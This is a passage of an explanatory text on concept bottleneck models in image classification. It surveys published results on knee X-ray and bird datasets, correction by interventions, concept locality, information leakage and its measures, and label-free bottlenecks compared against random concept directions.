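Joint training lets the label influence the units. Suppose, in an invented example, that a change to the backbone would cut the label loss by 0.05 but raise the concept loss by 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss rises by 0.45, so training avoids the change. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the total falls by 0.045, so training makes the change even though the concept scores get worse. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for X-rays and $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds, in each case choosing the value that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

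### Ten findings and 112 attributes

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 entries, each for one knee at one visit. The label is the severity of the arthritis. Radiologists grade it on a standard scale, which Koh and colleagues compress to grades from 0 to 3. The concepts are ten findings that radiologists use in grading. For each side of the knee, inner and outer, they record how narrow the joint space is and whether the femur and the tibia have bone spurs or hardened bone. Radiologists record the findings separately for each X-ray, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

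The head for this task is a three-layer network with about 3,150 weights rather than a weighted sum, so nobody could follow it by inspecting the weights. A user can still learn how it behaves by changing a finding and seeing what happens to the grade.

The bird dataset, CUB, covers 200 species. A single crowd worker labelled each photograph for 312 attributes, and workers might disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows have black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species have. As a result, all photographs of a species have the same attribute labels, even for parts of the bird that a photograph doesn't show.

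The table compares the three kinds of bottleneck with a standard network trained on the label alone. For knees, the error is the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of a miss but gives extra weight to large ones. The findings have a standard deviation of 1, so guessing the average every time would give an error of about 1. For birds, the error is the share of wrong answers. The standard network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes, simple models trained to predict each concept from the network's internal features.

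| Model | Grade error | Finding error | Species error | Attribute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On knee X-rays, the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, it reduces accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other methods. In both tasks, models trained on concept labels produced scores that matched those labels more closely than the scores probes recovered from the standard network. This training requires someone to supply the labels, though some later designs get their concepts from language models instead.

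### A radiologist corrects a finding

In another example with invented values, the backbone scores an X-ray 1 for narrowing on the inner side, 2 for a bone spur on the inner femur, and low for the other eight findings. The head turns these ten numbers into a grade of 1.9. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an image artifact and changes the 2 to 0. The software keeps the other nine values and reruns only the head, which now returns 1.2. If the same artifact had also raised the score for a spur on the tibia, that error would still affect the grade until she corrected it too.

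Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted findings with the dataset's labels, starting with the findings whose correction had helped most on separate data. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the grade error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the labels come from a single radiologist's reading, so the simulation represents a radiologist who always agrees with that reading.

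Correcting all ten findings would help much more. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports that an independently trained head had an error of 0.16 when given the true findings, compared with 0.44 when it used the backbone's scores. Most of the model's error therefore comes from the backbone, which nobody can read.

The labels probably make these corrections look slightly more effective than they would be with a clinician's own readings. Apart from joint space narrowing, radiologists recorded the findings only for participants who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit. The dataset that Koh and colleagues used has zeros for everyone else. Some zeros therefore mean that nobody checked for the finding. Because those zeros belong to people with low grades, the "true" findings give extra information about the grade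 that a clinician's own reading would not.

How much a correction helps depends on the training method. The independent model did best once all ten findings were correct, because its head had learned from true findings, but it did slightly worse than the others without corrections. A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse on the knees when it received the true findings, because its head had learned from unit values that differed too much from them. Koh and colleagues also tried a linear head, which is easier to read. Its accuracy before corrections was similar, but corrections helped it less, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

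For birds, Koh and colleagues simulated a user who answers whole questions, such as what colour the wing is, which sets all the wing-colour attributes at once. Accuracy improved substantially, but it took several answers because the questions came in random order. They call these results optimistic because the answers came from a list of attributes shared by all birds of a species. Each species has a different list, so a complete set of answers practically identifies the species.

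### Which part of the bird a score depends on

These experiments don't show which image features a concept score depends on, but Koh and colleagues did test one possible shortcut, the background. They cut the birds out and pasted them onto new scenes, giving each species one kind of background in training and shuffling the assignments at test time. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Koh and colleagues' explanation is that many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it well. Sharing attributes across species gives less protection against cues on the bird itself, because a crow's head appears with its black wings against any background.

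Margeloiu and colleagues looked for such cues with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly a score depends on it. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually changes an image of random noise into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. For "wing pattern", the map covered the entire bird in both joint and independent models. For "leg color", none of the three methods they tried highlighted the leg. However, Margeloiu and colleagues show only a few photographs and suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

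Their numerical evidence comes from knee X-ray models they trained with just one finding in the bottleneck. The jointly trained versions predicted the grade with errors between 0.44 and 0.50, but the true value of the same finding allowed errors no lower than 0.59 to 0.80. The bottleneck unit must therefore have carried information about the grade beyond the finding it was named after, a problem known as leakage.

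Huang and colleagues, who found that the "gray forehead" score barely changed without a head in the picture, also measured how often the evidence for an attribute seems to be in the right place. They drew a box 90 pixels wide around the peak of each attribute's heat map and checked whether it contained the body part that CUB's annotations give for that attribute. Across eight backbones, the standard concept bottleneck's boxes contained the right part in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases, although the model named the species correctly about 80% of the time. As with ProtoPNet's heat maps, a peak over the belly doesn't prove that the information came from the belly. Huang and colleagues then built a version that computes concepts from ProtoPNet-style prototypes, which raised the rate to between 42.4% and 70.5% with no loss of accuracy. Part of the gain could come from this version producing its maps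 differently.

A more direct test is to hide part of the image and see whether the concept score changes. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) did this for birds and everyday scenes in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*. They say a model respects locality if each concept score depends only on the region that shows the concept. For birds, blacking out the relevant body part changed the score by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, blacking out a bird's tail left the prediction of its tail colour unchanged.

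The averages are hard to interpret by themselves because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any one bird, and hiding a part may do little to a score already near zero. But Raman and colleagues also looked separately at confident predictions about tails, and even large masks changed these little. In everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the corresponding changes were 0.144 and 0.095. Hiding the right object mattered more there, perhaps because objects in a kitchen vary more independently than the parts of a bird.

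Raman and colleagues found a similar fault in simple drawings of squares and triangles, where one shape gives no information about its neighbours. Their models identified every shape correctly. Yet the researchers could move a shape's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest models, by optimising only the pixels outside that shape's area. Ordinary images don't contain such patterns, so the result is little guide to everyday errors. It does show that a model can be perfectly accurate and still depend on the wrong pixels, even when the data contain no shortcut.

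The clearest evidence about where the concept scores come from is a study by Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They built a model that computes each score from a single image patch 33 pixels wide, so the source of each score is known exactly. For attributes that were visible and correctly predicted, they checked how often this patch lay near the right body part.

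| Attributes of the | Species-level labels | Labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

When trained on species-level labels, the model computed wing, body and tail attributes mostly from the head. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered head attribute scores by 0.755, while blurring any other part lowered that part's attribute scores by only 0.135. Koh and colleagues used a different network but trained it on the same species-level labels, and training on such labels favors any cue that identifies the species.

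### How a wing score can come from the head

A concept score can be accurate, and correcting it can fix the head's prediction, even if the backbone computes the score from a different feature of the image. Suppose the yellow-winged species in a dataset are exactly the species with black caps. The backbone could then set the "yellow wing" score by detecting black caps. The score would be right on every test photograph from the same dataset, and if a user changed it to zero, the head would recompute the species from the new value. Neither check would reveal that the wing had no influence on the score. The fault would show only on a different kind of image, such as a black-capped bird with grey wings or a bird whose wings are behind a branch.

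Accuracy is an especially weak check on CUB. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model can get every attribute right by recognising the species and using its attribute list, without detecting any of the attributes in the photograph. They also found that the species lists agree with crowd workers' labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of the attributes. A model that reproduced the workers' labels exactly would therefore score about 82%, while the models of Koh and colleagues score about 97%. Some of the difference must come from the workers' mistakes, but some comes from attributes that are typical of the species and not visible in the photograph.

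We learn even less about the backbone from a successful correction, because the correction replaces the backbone's output. It tests whether the head responds sensibly to true values. Saralajew and colleagues argue that corrections can still mislead when a score is computed from the wrong place. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, a head trained on such scores learns to treat it as evidence of species. A user who inspects the beak and changes the score then enters a number that describes the beak, but the head uses it as evidence of species. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test this argument on corrections, and it applies to sequential and joint training, where the head learns from the backbone's scores. An independent head learns from the concept labels, so it avoids this particular mismatch.

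Using correlations can be sensible. A birdwatcher who can't see the tail will guess its colour from the rest of the bird, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that hidden tails in CUB leave a model little alternative. But they argue that users can no longer learn from such scores what the model found in the image, and that the scores fail more easily when unrelated parts of the picture change. Guessing from the head is fine for someone who only wants the species, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants reasons, because an explanation that lists a yellow wing, a white belly and a forked tail offers only one piece of evidence if the backbone computed all three scores from the bird's head.

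The fault may lie more in the labels than in the design. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained concept bottlenecks on 10,000 synthetic pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to predict the poker hand. When the cards appeared in many combinations and each picture had its own accurate concept labels, 70% to 80% of the positive evidence in saliency maps fell on the right card for most cards. For a network without concept training, the figure was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over the three cards would give.

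They then gave each poker hand one fixed set of cards, much as each species in CUB has one fixed list of attributes. The two and the four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so the model could not learn from the training data which was which. For most concepts, the evidence no longer came mainly from the right card. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than with the varied hands. Raman and colleagues also found that scores depended less on unrelated content when the training data contained more combinations of concepts.

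Real medical images are harder, as Furby and colleagues found when they repeated the experiment on chest X-rays. Each image had its own labels, most of them generated automatically from radiologists' reports. The saliency maps differed from concept to concept, as they should, but even for the best concept, just under 40% of the positive evidence fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. The knee X-rays also have separate labels for each image, which should help, but a worn knee may well have spurs on both the femur and the tibia. A model could then use one spur to score the other. Margeloiu and colleagues published saliency maps only for birds, so those maps can't show whether this happens with knees.

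## Extra information hidden in concept scores

A concept score is usually a fraction rather than a plain yes or no. A backbone might score "yellow belly" at 0.62 for one bird and 0.97 for another. Both scores round to "present", but the head receives the exact numbers, and if the gap between them depends on something other than bellies, the head can use that information too. Margeloiu and colleagues found this leakage in their knee X-ray models. They suspected that joint training was the cause, because it rewards the backbone for encoding anything useful about the label in the scores. Training the backbone on the concepts alone seemed to solve the problem.

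### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Their task was to decide whether handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset were odd or even. The bottleneck had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a head that relied on these true values would be right half the time. They trained the backbone on the concepts, froze it, and then trained the head on its scores. The head was right 69% of the time.

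The backbone's training did not reward separating odd digits from even ones, but a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for that concept. A 9 might score 0.02 for "is a 4", while a 0 scores 0.001. Such differences follow the general layout of the data. The activations for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the digit images vary most, and a model given only an image's position along that direction can tell odd from even 86% of the time.

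Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues used points on a plane, each belonging to one of three concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The backbone's scores predicted it with 95.9% accuracy, although they identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time. A model that worked directly from the points reached 99.3%. The backbone had passed the points on almost unchanged, so its scores carried extra information beyond the concepts. A developer who saw only the 95.9% and the 99.3% might wrongly conclude that the three concepts explain nearly everything about the task. When the researchers squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%, so the apparent value of the concepts depended partly on a technical choice.

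*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that rounding every score to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. A rounded score can differ from the true concept value only where the backbone makes a mistake, so any leaked information must come from the pattern of mistakes. For example, if a backbone wrongly detects bone spurs mainly in badly worn knees, its false alarms are evidence of wear. Mahinpei and colleagues prefer to keep the unrounded scores as a diagnostic. If the unrounded scores predict the label much better than the rounded ones, the concept list probably needs revision.

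Leakage gets worse when the list omits something. Mahinpei and colleagues generated examples from three independent numbers, and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. The bottleneck had units for the signs of only two of the numbers. Those signs settle the label when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise leave a coin flip, so a model that knows nothing else can reach 75%. The jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90%. Each of its two units predicted the sign of the omitted number with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

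The researchers then added a third, unlabelled unit, the simplest form of side channel, hoping that it would take up the missing information and leave the named units free of it. Across runs, its AUC for the missing sign averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that it doesn't line up consistently with the missing concept. But an AUC near 0 means that a unit tracks the sign in reverse, so such a wide spread suggests that the extra unit often tracked the sign in one direction or the other. The named units still predicted the missing sign, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, only slightly above the 0.64 and 0.66 in a model with all three concepts labelled. So the side channel seems to have removed most of the leakage caused by leaving a concept unlabelled, but little of the rest.

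### Counting the leaked information

Researchers measure leakage with mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. It is zero when $A$ and $B$ are independent. When $A$ determines $B$, it equals the total uncertainty about $B$, called the entropy $H(B)$.

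Suppose a concept and a label are two separate fair coin flips, so that neither reveals anything about the other. A backbone produces these scores for the concept:

| Concept | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 0.9 |
| Present | 0 | 0.6 |
| Absent | 1 | 0.4 |
| Absent | 0 | 0.1 |

Rounding the scores at 0.5 gives the correct concept every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. But each of the four scores occurs with only one label, so the exact score also determines the label. The score therefore carries the full 1 bit of information about the label, even though the true concept carries 0 bits.

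A flexible head can learn that scores of 0.9 and 0.4 mean label 1 and that 0.6 and 0.1 mean label 0, and it will never make a mistake. If a user then replaces each score with the concept's true value, 1 or 0, the head receives numbers it was never trained on. The nearest scores it was trained on are 0.9 and 0.1, so it will probably predict label 1 whenever the concept is present and label 0 whenever it is absent. Since the concept and the label are independent, accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

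A simpler head with one weight and one cut-off can do no better than 75% with these scores. Mutual information measures how much information a score makes available, not how much of it a particular head uses.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this idea into two measures. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a score carries about the label, as a share of the label's entropy:

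$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}.$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the score for concept $i$ and $c_i$ is its true value. In the coin-flip example, the result is $(1 - 0)/1 = 1$. The model's overall figure is the average over its concepts.

Interconcept leakage applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. Up to a scaling factor, it measures how far $I(\hat{c}_i; \hat{c}_j)$, the information two scores carry about each other, exceeds $I(c_i; c_j)$, the information the true values carry about each other. Subtracting $I(c_i; c_j)$ matters because many concepts occur together. If birds with red crests usually have black faces, the two scores should also be related, and only a relation stronger than the true one counts as leakage.

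Parisini and colleagues found that both measures strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions, and better than earlier measures do. They traced leakage to several causes, including too little training on the concept labels, an incomplete concept list, and a head that is too simple for the relation between concepts and label. They also examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. This design is meant to let through information about the label, but they found that it also lets through information about other concepts.

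However, a low leakage figure is reassuring only when the model predicts the label from its concept scores alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports these measures for one training run of each of four designs. Concept-task leakage was 0.108 for a design that represents concepts by probability distributions, 0.098 for the concept embedding model, 0.052 for the ordinary bottleneck, and 0.002 for an energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together. The energy-based model's concept scores leak almost nothing because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

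### The missing bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that standard training doesn't restrict the bottleneck to concept information, although the name suggests it does. The concept loss requires only that each concept be recoverable from its unit, so the unit can also carry other information. In the extreme case, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

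The coin-flip example shows how weak the restriction is. With the usual penalty for yes-or-no predictions, the leaky scores have an average concept loss of 0.31, where perfectly confident scores would have 0. But they let the label loss fall from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0. Leaking can therefore lower the total loss in joint training even when both losses count equally. With the weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds, the concept loss would add only 0.003. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 for a concept that is present could carry the label just as well, with almost no concept loss.

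Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss, which penalises whatever a unit contains beyond its concept. During training, a small extra component uses the concept's true value to predict a target value for the unit. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The loss grows with the squared distance between the unit and this target, so training pushes the unit towards the same value for every yellow-bellied bird, whatever its species. Random noise added to the units blurs small differences that remain. The loss reduces $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, the information that unit $z_j$ carries about the image $x$ once the concept $c_j$ is known.

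To test this, they withheld some facts about the images from the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those facts the units removed beyond what the concepts did. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with their model at the strongest setting of the new loss. Shapes3D contains artificial scenes with simple shapes, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

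| Data | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, new loss | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On the artificial scenes, the new loss removed all the extra information. It also removed information about the scene's orientation, which was unrelated to the label. Ordinary units had reduced uncertainty about the orientation by 20.6%, so information can leak even when training doesn't reward it. The loss was much less effective on photographs, and nearly all the extra information remained on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for such varied data.

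The collapse in accuracy on Shapes3D is what should happen when a bottleneck passes on only the listed concepts. Two other designs that restrict what reaches the head scored 29.7%, which suggests that the listed concepts support an accuracy of about 30% and that the remaining 70 points had come from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue for this reason that the fall shouldn't count against their model. Concept accuracy hardly changed (on birds it went from 96.3% to 95.8%), and at weaker settings of the loss their model gained more from interventions than the alternatives did on CIFAR-10 and CUB. The ordinary bottleneck sometimes got worse as users corrected more concepts.

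Even removing all leakage wouldn't establish that a unit responds to the right part of the bird. If yellow wings and black caps always occurred together, a "yellow wing" unit that actually detects black caps would have no leakage, so the fault that Saralajew and colleagues found in bird classifiers could remain.

### Training against the leakage score

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, took a more direct approach and made concept-task leakage part of the training loss. Their model, f-CBM, classifies images together with text and is built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The usual way to estimate mutual information is to sort scores into bins and count them, but the counts don't change smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can't minimize the estimate. Moreau and colleagues instead use a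 smooth estimate of the distribution of scores. Their loss squares the difference between the information a score carries about the task and the information the true concept carries, so it penalizes scores that carry too little as well as those that carry too much.

f-CBM also replaces the head's weighted sum with a sum of learned curves, one for each pair of concept and class, which a reader can plot like the curves of an additive model. A weighted sum may be unable to express how a concept relates to a label, and joint training then tends to distort the concept scores until the simple head works. A more flexible head makes this distortion less necessary.

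On a set of news articles with photographs in four categories, the leakage loss reduced concept-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. The new head reduced leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the error in the concept scores. Moreau and colleagues illustrate the effect with the concept "athletic performance". Early in training, its scores differed between articles about food, music and technology, even though athletic performance does not distinguish these subjects. Later, the three distributions nearly merged. In a test of interventions on the same articles, f-CBM was the only one of four models that kept improving with more corrections.

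The figures are partly a result of training, because Moreau and colleagues trained the model to lower the same quantity they then reported. The interventions are therefore more independent evidence. The news concepts were also labelled by software, not people. The software assigned their "true" values by using other neural networks to measure how similar each article and photograph was to the concept's name. If those similarity scores already contain extra information about the category, the measure treats it as part of the concept and doesn't count it.

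The results on birds were also weaker. Moreau and colleagues used 15 of the 200 species. With the larger version of CLIP, f-CBM had a concept-task leakage of 0.045, compared with 0.025 for an independently trained bottleneck, but it was much more accurate, at 85.3% against 72.3%. An unrestricted CLIP classifier reached 95.8%, so using concepts lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and still left some leakage.

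### The case for letting some information through

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in a position paper, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. The paper's main premise is that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because experts can't foresee every concept a task will need and labelling many concepts for every image is expensive. Language models can write the lists instead, but concept-based models built on those lists still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. Without leakage, incomplete lists lower accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that anyone will use a less accurate model.

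The proposal is to permit leakage but control where it goes. Imagine splitting the backbone's output into a part that interventions change, which holds the concepts, and a remainder $R$ that they leave alone. Leakage is benign, in Espinosa Zarlenga's terms, if it meets two conditions. One is sufficiency,

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

which means that the remainder supplies everything about the label $Y$ that the image $X$ contains and the concepts $C$ lack. The other is localisation, which means that whatever a concept contributes to the prediction is found in the part that interventions change. If the remainder held a second copy of "yellow belly", a user who corrected the concept would leave the copy in place.

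Adding another loss during training can encourage this. The software sets all the concept units to their true values, leaves the remainder unchanged, reruns the head, and penalises errors in the predicted label. This trains the head on true concepts, so the remainder only has to contribute what they lack. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this loss achieves sufficiency. The argument for localisation is more speculative. It assumes that neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions, and that copying a concept into the remainder would be needlessly complicated.

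The main experiment used only 22 of the usual 112 attributes in CUB. It compared two models with linear heads. The first, a hybrid, passed 500 unlabelled features to the head alongside the 22 concept scores. The second was an independently trained bottleneck, which has very little leakage because its head learns from true concept values.

| | Hybrid with 500 extra features | Independent bottleneck |
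|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept accuracy (AUC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The hybrid also improved when a simulated user corrected its concepts, whereas a hybrid of the same size trained without the added loss barely responded to corrections. In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 internal units of a network with no concept loss and trained the network with the intervention loss. It became responsive to corrections, and the chosen units came to predict their concepts with an AUC of 80.8%.

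Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the hybrid uses concepts the same way as the leak-free model by counting, for each species, how many of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both heads. The average was 4.31. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared 2.01 with the leak-free model. The match is striking because the hybrid's top five could have come from any of 522 inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who calls the leak-free model interpretable should not say the same of the hybrid.

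### Corrections along the way

Interventions, one of the two main supports for this argument, have turned out to be less dependable than the curves suggested. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied what happens when a user corrects only some of the concepts, which is the normal case because few people will check 50 entries for every photograph. They prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and still have an arbitrarily large loss when a user enters correct concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the two conditions don't guarantee useful interventions, because these also depend on how the head uses its inputs.

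Correcting a concept's value does not change the side channel. Suppose the backbone tends to miss yellow bellies in dim photographs, and the head has learned to compensate by using an unlabelled feature that responds to dim photographs of yellow-bellied birds. If a user then corrects the missing belly, the head counts it twice. More generally, the correction gives the head a combination of values that did not occur in training.

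Verghese and colleagues tested hybrids on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. For each model, they simulated 512 random orders of correction and tracked the average label loss after every step. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the label loss by 0.0019 on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the label loss was at some point higher than it was with no corrections. The largest such rise averaged 0.0054, nearly three times the final reduction. These changes are small, but a user who stops halfway can't tell whether the corrections so far have helped or hurt.

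To reduce this harm, the researchers used a loss that penalises the model whenever one further correction makes the prediction worse. It cut the worst rise to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more information, so the problem is greatest in the incomplete settings that Espinosa Zarlenga wrote the defence for.

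### What 500 unlabelled features might contain

Even if further training made every correction helpful, that would show only that the head responds sensibly to the 22 concepts. The test holds the 500 other features fixed, so it would reveal nothing about them.

The matching weights don't reveal much about the extra features either. A list of the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of the small ones. In an invented case, five concepts with weights of 2.0 could add at most 10 to a species' total, while 500 extra features with weights of 0.05 and values of 1 would add 25. The two models' lists would still match, even though most of the total would come from features without names. Concept scores also lie between 0 and 1, but the extra features aren't limited to that range, so one with a small weight can make a large contribution. The share of each prediction that comes from the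 named concepts would be more informative, and it is easy to calculate for a linear head.

The hybrid's accuracy on the test photographs is 25.7 percentage points higher than the leak-free model's, although its concept scores are no better. So for at least a quarter of the photographs, it identifies the right species where a model restricted to the same 22 concepts fails, probably by using unlabelled features that are missing from the explanation. These may well be good features, such as the 90 attributes that the experiment left out, but the user cannot tell.

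Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. The first point is fair, since a user of the hybrid can still find out that it mistook a grey wing for a black one. The second confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining how a model gets from its scores to its prediction. An incomplete list can't do the former, but it can fully do the latter for a model with no side channel, even when the prediction is wrong, because the prediction depends on nothing else. Losing this guarantee is a real drawback of the hybrid, which gives it up in exchange for accuracy. Developers may reasonably accept that exchange, and Steerling-8B's developers did so for a language model with a similar residual.

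Extra information matters most when it lets a model use shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside because shortcuts affect all neural networks. Shortcuts do arise in all networks, but Baniecki and Biecek saw part of the appeal of named concepts as ensuring that any shortcut would at least have a name, and a side channel lets a model use one that doesn't. In the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, the photographs of half the bird species carried JPEG compression marks. A hybrid model trained on those photographs could encode the marks in its 500 extra features while its concept scores stayed accurate, correcting those scores still worked, and its five largest weights for each species still belonged to concepts such as crests and bellies.

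## Bottlenecks that work as well with meaningless concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model passed 500 unlabelled features to its head. Even when every unit has a name, a model with enough units can pass on just as much unnamed information. This is mostly a problem for concept bottlenecks built without hand-made labels, which often have hundreds of concepts and no true values to check them against.

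### Concepts without hand labels

Koh and colleagues trained their models on images with concept labels, which few datasets have. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models avoid most of this labeling and training. They freeze a trained backbone and add two small stages. A projection turns the backbone's features into concept scores, and a head turns the scores into a prediction. Both stages are usually linear, so they only compute weighted sums.

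Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the projection from example images. For the concept "stripes", they take 50 images with stripes and 50 without, which can come from a different dataset, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups by their backbone features. The classifier's weights form a vector $v$ that points from "no stripes" towards "stripes". If $f$ is the list of features for a new image, its score for stripes is

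$$s = \frac{f \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which measures how far the features lie along that vector. If the backbone is CLIP, developers can skip the example images. CLIP encodes text and images in the same space, so its encoding of the word "stripes" can serve as $v$.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the original classifier was right 70.1% of the time. A bottleneck of 170 concepts learned from example images reached 52.0%, and one with 527 concepts taken from text reached 60.0%. A bottleneck of eight concepts separated benign from malignant skin lesions with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original model.

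Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the choice of concepts as well. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Software then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too similar to a class name. CLIP rated how well each training image matched each remaining phrase, and training adjusted the projection until each unit's activations correlated with CLIP's ratings for its phrase. The resulting model had 824 concepts for CIFAR-100 and an accuracy of 65.1%. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) lists some unsuitable concepts that the filters failed to remove for photographs of birds, including "a loud, harsh cry" and "a Mohs hardness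 of 10".

A later design, *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024), gets its labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and draws a box around whatever matches it in the image. For each training image, the detector searches only for the phrases listed for that image's class. A concept is labeled "present" if the detector draws a box for it with high enough confidence, and every other concept is labeled "absent". The projection then learns to predict these labels.

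### Random directions in place of concepts

Replacing the concepts with meaningless ones can show how much they contribute to accuracy. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) filled the projection with random numbers, scaled each vector to length 1, froze the result and trained only the head. Each "concept" was an arbitrary mixture of all the backbone's features.

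On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of the same backbone without a bottleneck. The researchers also trained post-hoc, label-free and VLG models, whose concepts came from labelled images, a knowledge graph or a language model. These were only marginally more accurate than models using the same number of random vectors. The pattern was similar on CUB, the simpler CIFAR-10, and a set of synthetic images called Elements.

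Accuracy on the task is not evidence that the concept names are right. If a developer attached the names "whiskers" and "fur" to two random vectors, the model would classify just as well and still print an explanation for every prediction.

### How a head can recover the backbone's features

Suppose a backbone outputs two features for an image, with values 2 and 1, and the original network computes its "cat" score as 4 times the first feature minus 2 times the second, which gives 6. A bottleneck replaces the two features with their sum, 3, and their difference, 1. A developer labels the sum "whiskers" and the difference "fur".

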